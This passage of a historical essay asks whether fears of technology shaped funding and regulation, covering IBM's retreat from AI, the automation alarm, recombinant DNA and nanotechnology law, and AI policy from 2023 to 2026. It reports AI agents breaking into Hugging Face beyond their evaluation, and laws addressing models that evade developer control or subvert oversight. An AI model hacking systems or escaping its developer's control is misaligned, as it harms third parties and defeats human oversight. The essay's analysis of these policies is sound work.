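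Nothing in Reagan's conduct suggests that he took the second lesson from the film either. Six months after watching it, he signed the appropriations that paid for the first year of Strategic Computing, and he continued to back SDI. His signature is weak evidence of his views on Strategic Computing, which was one small item in a defence bill worth many billions. His support for SDI is better evidence, because missile defence was his own project and he had every opportunity to ask whether a person or a computer would give the order to fire.

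## Cases in which fear of a technology is said to have changed funding or rules

Historians can date the directive that followed Reagan's question about *WarGames* and compare it with the film. Four other episodes help show how much evidence to expect when a fear reaches people who control money or rules: IBM's retreat from AI around 1960, the American alarm over automation in the 1960s, the restrictions on genetic engineering in the 1970s, and a 2003 law on nanotechnology.

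### IBM and the "quick moron"

According to a well-known story, IBM gave up AI around 1960 because thinking machines frightened its customers. If true, this is the earliest case of fear ending funding for AI, although the funding came from a company rather than a government.

It is clear how IBM's work on AI began. Nathaniel Rochester, the chief designer of IBM's 701 computer, was one of four people who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting from which AI took its name. At IBM he supervised Arthur Samuel's checkers program, Alex Bernstein's chess program and Herbert Gelernter's program for proving geometry theorems. John McCarthy, another of the four, advised on the geometry program. He recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) that it grew out of Marvin Minsky's idea that a program should try to prove only statements that are true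 in the diagram. McCarthy had thought IBM was "a good bet" to pursue AI vigorously.

There is less evidence about how IBM's AI work declined. The National Research Council reports that IBM's interest cooled and that an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, but the Council gives no reason for that position. It also reports that work on checkers and chess continued, so IBM cut back its AI research but did not stop it.

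The explanation based on fear comes from *Machines Who Think* (1979), Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, which relied heavily on interviews with the field's pioneers. *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from NCCU, a university in Taiwan, quotes the main passage. IBM had let Bernstein use its first 704 computer for chess in the hope of showing businesspeople that computers could solve hard problems. Then stockholders challenged the company's president, Thomas Watson Jr., to explain why he was wasting money on games. Sales executives also began to worry that customers would find the machines too psychologically threatening to buy. IBM responded with a hard-sell campaign that presented the computer as "a quick moron" that did only what people told it to.

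Neither complaint quite supports the popular story. The stockholders objected to waste, which is a reason to stop the chess work even if nobody fears the machine. The sales executives were predicting how customers might react, and the passage doesn't mention any customer refusing a computer. Moreover, IBM's remedy was advertising. A company that advertises its computer as a moron may well want its researchers to stop announcing that it plays chess, but that inference needs its own evidence. NCCU makes it by citing Daniel Crevier's history *AI* (1993) for the claim that Watson had had enough, and concludes that IBM suspended the AI projects as a result.

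Later versions made the fear more prominent. According to IT Jungle (2014), a trade publication for users of IBM computers, Rochester returned from Dartmouth with news that "frightened IBM's customers right out of their wingtips". In this version, the fear belongs to the customers rather than the sales executives. The article also credits the Dartmouth meeting with a forecast that machines would do any human work within twenty years, but Herbert Simon published that forecast in the 1960s, so it cannot have alarmed anyone in 1956.

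| Account | Years after 1960 | Who objected, and why |
|---|---|---|
| McCorduck, 1979 | 19 | Stockholders, because of waste; sales executives, because customers might feel threatened |
| Crevier, 1993 | 33 | Stockholders, because the research seemed frivolous; customers, because "electronic brains" frightened them |
| National Research Council, 1999 | 39 | An internal report, for reasons not given |
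| IT Jungle, 2014 | 54 | Customers, because the Dartmouth forecasts frightened them |

These accounts are not independent, since most retellings go back to McCorduck and Crevier. McCorduck also wrote with a theme in mind, people's long fascination with thinking machines and dread of them. The historian of economics Mirowski (2003) argues in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years* that her own interviews suggested a different kind of history. The programmer J. C. Shaw told her that he had seen AI as a way past the limits of existing problem-solving methods, not as the threat of science fiction. Shaw worked at RAND, an Air Force research institute, so he did not witness events at IBM, but his remark is a reason to be careful with her emphasis on fear. Another reason is that AI researchers may have preferred to think their programs were frightening rather than unprofitable.

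Some independent evidence suggests that the sales executives had reason to worry. According to Penn State, the historian Yood believes the image of the computer as a "giant brain" was perhaps the biggest reason computers were slow to reach their potential in the 1950s. In one cartoon of the time, a tearful executive feels attached to a button because it does the job he used to do. Yood also found that senior managers were reluctant to hand over data to computer staff, which they saw as a loss of authority. A salesman could have met many people who feared for their jobs and standing without meeting anyone who expected machines to take over.

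IBM may also have cut back the research for other reasons. The games earned nothing, the company was concentrating on faster machines, and Rochester, who had championed the research, spent 1958–59 at MIT. The internal report of 1960 could settle the matter if it gave customers' fears as a reason, but no one has produced it. On the present evidence, worry about customers probably changed IBM's advertising and may have contributed to the decision on research.

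### The automation alarm of the 1960s

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Johnson a memorandum expressing fears about the effect of machines on jobs. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", a blend of "cybernetics" and "automation". The committee argued that machines would soon produce so much with so little labour that wages could no longer be the main way of distributing income, and it asked the government to guarantee everyone an income.

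Later that year the government created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Wider alarm about automation explains this much better than the memorandum does, and it matches the commission's name and task. Automation had been a national issue since before Johnson took office, so he would have had reason to appoint a commission without the memorandum.

The commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. It found that technology destroyed particular jobs but that total unemployment depended mainly on how fast the economy grew. It recommended public jobs for people who could not find other work and a minimum income for families, but did not ask the government to slow the adoption of new technology.

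Government funding for AI grew throughout the alarm. The National Research Council dates the great expansion from 1962, when ARPA (now DARPA) opened its computing office. The office made Stanford its third main AI centre after McCarthy moved there in 1963, and increased Stanford's allocation in 1965, the year between the commission's creation and its report. MIT's Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to share one computer, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. A fourth centre, at the Stanford Research Institute, followed in 1966.

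By Garvey's account, the alarm had already faded when the cuts came at the start of the 1970s. AI funding therefore rose while people were afraid and fell after they had calmed down, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear restrained research. NCCU nevertheless blames the slowdown partly on people who found AI "so smart and scary" that it might take their jobs, and on others who thought the hardware inadequate. Doubts about the hardware fit the timing much better than fear of AI does.

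Garvey suggests that fear and funding could rise together because the same statements could alarm workers and attract sponsors. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell wrote that machines already existed that "think, that learn, and that create", and that their abilities would grow until they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The mathematician Richard Bellman replied that this was magnificent but not scientific writing. Simon and Newell answered that they believed these developments were only a decade away and wanted intellectual leaders to concern themselves with them.

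Garvey goes further and says that such promises persuaded ARPA to fund AI at unprecedented levels. That may be too simple, since the large sums began four years later and J. C. R. Licklider, who then ran the computing office, justified AI as a key to better military command systems. Whether or not the promises persuaded ARPA, the fear did it no harm because ARPA worked for the Defense Department, while the commission dealt with employment and income. No one whose approval ARPA needed had a reason to object on behalf of displaced workers, and the remedies under discussion required no change to research.

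People also feared being outdone by machines. *Fortune* magazine ran a long article, *Will the Computer Outwit Man* (Burck, 1964), which considered the possibility that computers would surpass human brainpower. Their judgements would then be superior too, Burck wrote, "and man finally will be outwitted". He treated this as a question to settle by examining AI research. Business leaders could read about something close to a fear of machine takeover in the year the government set up its commission, but the commission's task was to study jobs.

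### Recombinant DNA

There is a much clearer record of how biologists dealt with the speculative risks of recombinant DNA. Soon after they learned to make it in the early 1970s, some of them worried that a harmless laboratory bacterium might acquire a gene for a toxin, for antibiotic resistance or for causing cancer, and then escape and infect people, although nobody had yet fallen ill in this way.

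In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*. They asked colleagues around the world to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that inserted DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting. Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, were asking for limits on their own work, since they had helped to invent the technique used in these experiments.

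The next steps followed the letter closely. NIH set up the committee in October 1974. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards suited to each experiment's estimated danger. The NIH committee first met the day after the conference ended. In June 1976, NIH issued guidelines that banned some experiments and assigned others to one of four levels of laboratory protection, from ordinary good practice to sealed facilities.

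This is close to an ideal case for process tracing because each link has a date and a document. The people who gave the warning described the danger before the rule existed, and the rule dealt with that danger. A rival explanation would have to account for why the rule restricted the same experiments that the letter had singled out.

The scientists at Asilomar probably had mixed motives. Lawyers warned them that they could be held liable for accidents, and some researchers hoped that regulating themselves would prevent stricter control from outside. But they would have had little reason to fear lawsuits or a hostile Congress if people had not taken the danger seriously.

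Warnings from specialists did more than public fear to bring about the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant DNA research, and much of the public controversy came afterwards. In the summer of 1976 the Cambridge, Massachusetts, city council, alarmed by plans for a laboratory at Harvard, halted some of the research for several months. Members of Congress introduced bills to regulate it, but none passed. The guidelines remained conditions for NIH funding, and private companies did not have to obey them.

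NIH could write the guidelines quickly because ways to reduce the risk were available. Laboratories already had sealed cabinets and filtered air for handling dangerous germs. Biologists at Asilomar proposed also using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Officials could require these precautions, inspect for them and refuse grants to anyone who did not have them. NIH relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s onward as evidence of safety accumulated. The fear had changed how scientists worked and the conditions for their funding, but it had not ended support for the field.

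### The nanotechnology act of 2003

The U.S. Congress wrote something close to the fear of an AI takeover into law in the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler had warned that tiny self-copying machines might multiply out of control. In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned of that danger together with the danger from intelligent robots in a widely read *Wired* essay.

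Section 2 of the act lists eleven activities for a national nanotechnology programme. The tenth is to ensure that researchers consider ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns, including the use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Section 5 orders the National Research Council to make a one-time study of whether nanotechnology needs standards, guidelines or strategies for responsible development. The study's subjects include "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices", their release into nature, and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI.

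The wording identifies a worrying capability but not the harm it might cause. A legislator could have been concerned that superior AI would escape control, take people's jobs or belong only to the rich. The clause on self-replicating machines is easier to interpret, since their release into nature would matter mainly if people could not stop them. The legislative history printed with the act lists a committee report from each chamber, and these are the obvious places to look for the reasons. The U.S. Senate passed the bill on 18 November 2003 and the House passed it two days later.

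Fear of falling behind is far more prominent in the same list. The fifth activity is to ensure American leadership in nanotechnology, and the sixth is to make American industry more competitive. Section 5 also requires regular reviews that compare the United States with other countries.

The money followed the competitive aims. President Clinton had launched a national initiative in 2000, and the Congressional Research Service (2009) reports that Congress first funded it in fiscal 2001 and increased the appropriations in every later year. The growth therefore began before the act and continued after it. The act authorised the following sums for five agencies, which means that it permitted spending that Congress still had to provide in separate laws:

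| Agency | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $385.0m | $424.0m | $449.0m | $476.0m |
| Department of Energy | $317.0m | $347.0m | $380.0m | $415.0m |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | $68.2m | $75.0m | $80.0m | $84.0m |
| NASA | $34.1m | $37.5m | $40.0m | $42.3m |
| Environmental Protection Agency | $5.5m | $6.1m | $6.4m | $6.8m |
| Total | $809.8m | $889.6m | $955.4m | $1,024.1m |

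The total for the four years is about $3.7 billion, and the annual sum rises by 26 per cent. The agency responsible for the environment receives less than 1 per cent. The act's table has no line for societal concerns, but officials had to report their spending on them each year, and research centres had to include some work on them. Congress also provided for citizens' panels and a centre to study nanotechnology's effects on society.

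The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* shows that it formed a committee for the study in response to the act and took its instructions from section 5. The committee's report, *A Matter of Size*, came out in 2006, after Congress's deadline of June 2005. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how quickly or accurately products could be built molecule by molecule, and it recommended experiments. Congress did not follow the report with limits on self-replicating machines or on AI.

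Most of the act still stands. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, many of the act's provisions have no end date, although its funding authorisations ended with fiscal 2008. Congress has since changed the reviews from every three years to every four, but it has left in the United States Code the instruction to study self-replicating machines, which reflects a fear but restricts no one.

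### Traces missing from the 1980s programmes

| Case | Who warned | Trace in the record | Remedy | Effect on money | Effect on rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, about 1960 | Sales executives, about customers; stockholders, about waste | Later histories; an internal report whose reasons are unknown | Advertising | IBM reduced its support for AI; fear is an unproven cause | None |
| Automation, 1964–66 | Campaigners, economists and politicians | A memorandum, a commission and its report | Public jobs and a minimum income | None visible on AI, which received more | None on research |
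| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | The scientists doing the work | A letter, a moratorium, a conference and guidelines, all dated | Sealed laboratories, weakened bacteria, bans on some experiments | Grants depended on following the guidelines | Detailed limits on experiments |
| Nanotechnology, 2003 | Technologists and writers | Clauses in a statute; a study | Research, public discussion and a one-time study | Funding rose before and after the act | A duty to consider concerns, but no limits |

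In the recombinant DNA case, people whom the funder trusted named a danger and asked the funder for something it could do. The 1980s AI programmes also had trusted critics, but they wanted limits on unreliable machines in war. No group of leading AI researchers is known to have asked DARPA, MITI, the British government or the European Commission to postpone a line of research because the machines might escape control. None of the four sponsors set up a committee on that danger or required grant recipients to guard against it.

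The lack of a technical remedy may partly explain this. Nobody in 1983 knew how to build the equivalent of a sealed laboratory for a machine more intelligent than its makers, and no such machine was in prospect. But even without a remedy, legislators can order a study of a speculative risk, as they did in the nanotechnology act. A study would have cost little and been easy to add to a programme worth hundreds of millions. Japan's planners came closest when they printed a warning about computers turning against mankind, but they attached no study or research theme to it.

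Officials' silence about superhuman AI in the 1980s would be stronger evidence if the 2003 nanotechnology act had come from the same decade. By 2003 the idea had been in serious books and magazines for longer, and a member of Congress may have found it less embarrassing to mention than an official would have in 1983. Congress was also adding the clause to a popular bill.

The choice of comparison cases can also make the influence of fear look easier to detect than it usually is. *How well will policy-makers handle AGI*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, lists recombinant DNA and molecular nanotechnology among the precedents it might study. Both are natural choices because they are well known, partly through the letters, meetings and laws they produced. If fear led one manager to turn down one proposal, it would leave almost no record, and nobody would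 include it in such a list.

The nanotechnology case is also a reason for historians to give less weight to any mention they find. In the earlier illustration of Bayes' theorem, a mention raised the analyst's estimate from 20 per cent to 78 per cent because she put the chance of an irrelevant mention at only 5 per cent. Congress wrote superhuman AI into a statute and then carried on funding as before, so she might raise that chance to 30 per cent. Her estimate would then rise only to about 37 per cent, or 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24). To be convinced, she would need to find the mention connected to a decision, as the 1974 letter was connected to the guidelines.

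If McCorduck is right, IBM responded to a fear of thinking machines by changing how it described its computers, which suggests looking at publicity as well as research. The closest parallel in the 1980s is DARPA's removal of "super intelligent" from the title of its plan, though Conway may have had other reasons.

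## AI policy from 2023 to 2026 under the same tests

In September 2026, 43 years after DARPA dropped "super intelligent" from the title of its plan, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House hoped the new name would capture the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The analysis also mentions a poll in which 53 per cent of people preferred the old name and 9 per cent the new one.

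By 2026, governments had been naming loss of control as a danger for three years. Historians can therefore trace the fear of an AI takeover from a warning to an official text, and then to funding or a legal duty. They know much less about the reasons policymakers actually acted on, because most of the private papers are still closed.

### The British summit and safety institute

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, spoke about AI at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) records him saying that the easy speech, and the one he really wanted to give, would have been about AI's opportunities. He then warned about terrorists and criminals. Newswav's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* reports that he went on to describe what he called the "most unlikely but extreme"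 danger, that humanity "could lose control of AI completely". He added that people did not need to lose sleep over it. Around the same time, he announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new types of AI.

No minister is known to have cited fear of an AI takeover when Britain launched the Alvey Programme, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak did so in 2023 when he announced a new public institute for testing AI. The fear was therefore clearly among his stated reasons. It is harder to show that it was a necessary one, because terrorism, fraud and cyberattacks would also have justified the institute, and Sunak presented them as more likely.

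The governments at the Bletchley Park summit adopted a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration warns of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want, which was Norbert Wiener's concern in 1960. The declaration cannot have led to the creation of the institute, because Sunak had already announced it.

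The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised investment in safe AI for the rest of the decade and announced partnerships on testing with the United States and Singapore. Historians would need the institute's accounts broken down by type of risk to find out how much spending resulted from fear of an AI takeover, since testing whether a model helps people make chemical weapons has nothing to do with machines escaping control. The institute's launch placed no legal duty on companies.

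### New York's RAISE Act

New York did impose such duties. When the state senate passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, its sponsor quoted the International AI Safety Report, written by a panel of expert advisers, in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. The report warned that future systems might lead to "society losing control over general-purpose AI". The same sentence warned of lost jobs, hacking and biological attacks. The sponsors repeated the quotation when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025.

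She signed a revised version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
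- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The third item puts takeover fear into a statute in almost the same words used to define that fear. The law covers "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A large computer of the late 1970s would have taken about 160 billion years to do that much arithmetic.

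Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Every three months they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model will evade human oversight. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties go much further than the nanotechnology act of 2003, in which Congress only asked that superhuman AI be considered and studied.

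The law that New York's legislature first passed was stricter:

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model acts on its own | Reportable if it gives evidence of a greater risk of critical harm | Loss of control is reportable if it kills or injures someone |
| A model deceives its developer | No separate category | Reportable if it subverts the developer's controls and materially raises catastrophic risk |
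| A dangerous model | Developers may not release it if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Developers must publish how they assess and reduce the risk |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the earlier reporting rule, and Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) covers the earlier ban and fines. The new maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for the heavier duties, so the fine alone would hardly deter a company subject to them.

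In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's sponsors said technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill it or water it down. The sponsors had an interest in making their victory look hard-won, but a surviving campaign page supports part of their account. On it, the AI Alliance, an industry group, warned that the act would put New York's AI community "at risk of falling behind". Here the fear of falling behind concerned a single state. The changes came after the campaign, though Hochul may also have wanted New York's rules to resemble California's. Drafts and letters from the governor's office would show which mattered more.

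New York's RAISE Act has led to little public spending. Large developers pay for the new state office that enforces it and must register there by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that a related research centre at Binghamton University has $55 million in donations and capital. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

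### What the Hugging Face break-in can explain

New York's legislators acted on a forecast of danger. The act's findings mention "concern" that advanced systems could have dangerous capabilities, and Hochul signed both versions before the most serious known incidents. In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 found that OpenAI's own agents had probably carried it out on 11–13 July.

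After this event in July 2026, one part of the fear of an AI takeover was no longer speculative, because an agent had escaped its developer's control and entered someone else's computers. But the risk that machines would replace people as decision-makers was still speculative.

It is uncertain whether the final text of New York's law would have required OpenAI to report the break-in, had the law been in force. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and no known damage near $1 billion. The clause on deception excludes tests designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI could have argued that this exception applied, since METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. The June 2025 version of the law fits the case better. It covered a model that acted other than at a user's request, if this was evidence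 of a greater risk, but legislators had removed that clause before the break-in.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 looks much more like a response to events. Trump signed it with the leaders or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits them to ensuring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The behaviour this rules out is close to what agents had done that summer. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their agents hacked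 other companies.

The incidents match the wording in timing and subject, which is good evidence that they influenced it, though officials had worried about AI and cybersecurity earlier. In June, before the break-in, Trump had ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. The accord also puts little pressure on anyone. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement includes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

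In a September post quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and described the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world as a hoax. His signature on the accord is therefore poor evidence that he feared an AI takeover. A politician can want companies to stop their AI agents from hacking without believing that machines will ever rule people, and nothing in the accord depends on that belief.

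### A bill that was older than it looked

The FRONTIER Act shows how dates alone can mislead. Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues introduced the bill in Congress on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and a historian who had only these dates could easily conclude that the attack produced the bill. The bill would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk".

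However, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the bill as drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) dates that broader bill to 4 June and reports that it already included audits of the leading developers every six months. The main idea therefore predated the attack, although the attack may have persuaded members to move faster or made others more willing to listen. The sponsors also cited both safety and competition. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill will protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States the global leader in AI.

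Later changes are more likely to reflect the summer's events. In November, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill to require more incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new ones with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico for this and reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The audits address the mechanism I. J. Good described in 1965. Comparing the June, July and November texts would show which safeguards members of Congress wanted before the break-in and which they added later.

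Other legislators went further. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency existed. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include a system's ability to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Representative Ted Lieu planned to press for a law requiring companies to keep the technical means to switch off their systems. These proposals express fear of an AI takeover more openly than anything in the records of the 1980s programmes, but Congress had passed none of them by the start of December 2026.

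| Decision | Danger named | Mainly a response to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute, 2023 | Misuse; humanity losing control | Forecasts | A public body and promised investment |
| RAISE Act, 2025–26 | Weapons; unsupervised crimes; a model evading control | Forecasts | Duties and fines; developers pay for the regulator |
| White House accord, 2026 | Unintended hacking; biological and chemical threats | Events, on top of earlier worries | Voluntary promises |
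| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Catastrophic risk; later also self-improvement | Forecasts at first, then perhaps events | Not law |

### China and the larger sums

Fear of falling behind is still the usual justification for federal action on AI. Trump dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to ensure that America "continues to lead the World". It had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. The Justice Department set up its own task force the same month. In the founding memorandum, as described in the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the department discusses protecting American leadership and stopping foreign states and criminals from misusing the technology. The article's description includes the possibility of people stealing or abusing AI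 systems, but not of the systems acting on their own.

The trade in advanced chips better shows how much money this fear can affect, because a country that lacks the chips will find it harder to train powerful models. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted deliveries of its H200 chip to China. At an illustrative price of $10,000 each, the approved chips would be worth about $8.8 billion, or 160 times the funding for New York's research centre.

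Fear of China does not explain the whole amount. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, so for a time commercial interest was the stronger influence. Congress was more alarmed than the administration, as it had been over Japan in 1983. In November 2026 the leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. A scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had increased support for the restrictions.

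On this evidence, the fear of falling behind affected far larger sums than takeover fear did, although the two figures measure different things: a company's lost revenue from a blocked sale and a research centre's spending. Takeover fear had more effect on legal duties, mainly in the states. Neither fear necessarily explains most private investment in AI, since companies also invest because they expect to profit.

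### Why companies warn about their own products

Some critics suspect that AI companies stress catastrophe to win attention or favourable rules. If the critics are right, companies would ask for weaker rules in private than their warnings imply, and the rules they propose would benefit them.

The best available test is a draft bill from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He warned that in as little as six months to a year, AI agents acting together might be able to seize the whole internet. In October, Politico reported that the company had been offering the bill to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion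 in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

Much of the bill suits Anthropic. It would override some state laws, including California's, and make it harder for the federal government to repeat what it did in June, when it forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, an arrangement that Truthout calls a conflict of interest. Legal analyst Charlie Bullock thought the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. None of the reported terms would slow the industry down unless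 a disaster were imminent.

Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill followed a framework the company had published earlier in the year, so the proposals were less secret than the headlines implied. The bill would let a judge halt Anthropic's own products, and Bullock said it was more than other leading developers had done. A company that wanted a divided Congress to pass any law would also have reason to propose a modest one. The draft therefore shows that self-interest influenced the remedy, but not that Amodei disbelieved his warning.

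Actions that hurt a company would be better evidence of its sincerity. Signing the White House accord required little sacrifice. Anthropic has suffered losses since the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February, but these are evidence of sincerity only if the company could have avoided them by keeping quiet about danger. The companies' talk of pacing development has hurt them more clearly, because plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits accusing them of coordinating to hold AI back. But executives may not have expected the suits when they spoke.

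New York's law does not fit the theory neatly. In June 2025 the bill's sponsor argued for it by quoting OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, but much of the industry fought the bill. The critics can answer that the act mostly requires what the biggest developers already did voluntarily, as its findings acknowledge. But it exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the heaviest duties, whereas a rule designed to keep newcomers out would have burdened smaller companies most.

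If an AI executive made an admission like Robert Cooper's about Japan, or if internal messages contradicted the public warnings, that would be much stronger evidence of insincerity than any draft bill.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out nearer harms

Critics also say that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms that are already happening. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported this objection from experts in 2023. The Internet Governance Project makes a similar case in presenting a paper by its director, Milton Mueller. He argues that machines cannot have a single general intelligence like a person's, that people wrongly attribute human goals and a wish to survive to them, and that superior calculation would not give a machine unlimited power over the physical world and its institutions. The project says the resulting fear diverts resources, encourages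 overregulation and centralises control of the digital economy.

The break-in at Hugging Face is relevant to only part of Mueller's argument. Agents can get into a company's computers without anything like a wish to survive, so the danger could be real even if Mueller is right about human-like motives. But breaking into one company falls far short of controlling a society's institutions, and his third argument is about the difference between the two.

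New York's record gives little support to the claim that speculative harms divert attention from present ones. While the state was preparing to enforce the RAISE Act, it also had a law requiring operators of AI companions to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to try to detect suicidal thoughts. In October 2026 Hochul signed another law, which limits manipulative behaviour by chatbots towards children. Legislators dealt with both kinds of harm within two years. They might have done more about present harms if they had ignored speculative ones, but nobody has identified a measure they dropped for that reason.

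Voters do not seem to have forgotten more immediate worries either. In one exit poll at the midterm elections of November 2026, 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, whose effects on electricity bills and water supplies are unrelated to machine takeover. The poll combined AI with data centres in one question, so it does not show how many of the 56 per cent feared losing control of machines. The Canadian survey of 1971 had a similar problem. Because an exit poll records opinion at one moment, it also cannot show whether a warning changed anyone's priorities.

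### How analysts chose their analogies in 2013

Ten years before the Bletchley summit, the research institute MIRI asked how well policy-makers would handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Its researcher, Jonah Sinick, looked for past events that resembled the arrival of AGI. He and his colleague at MIRI settled on six points of comparison:

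- The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time.
- The world has little experience of it.
- A good outcome may require difficult cooperation between countries.
- Preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
- Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
- Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

They set climate change aside mainly because they expected it to do far less damage than AI, and because most of the harm would fall on poor people rather than on policy-makers. Solar storms also seemed too small a danger, even at the top of estimates ranging from $30 million to $30 billion a year. Smallpox was a poor match because the disease was thousands of years old when the campaign to eradicate it began.

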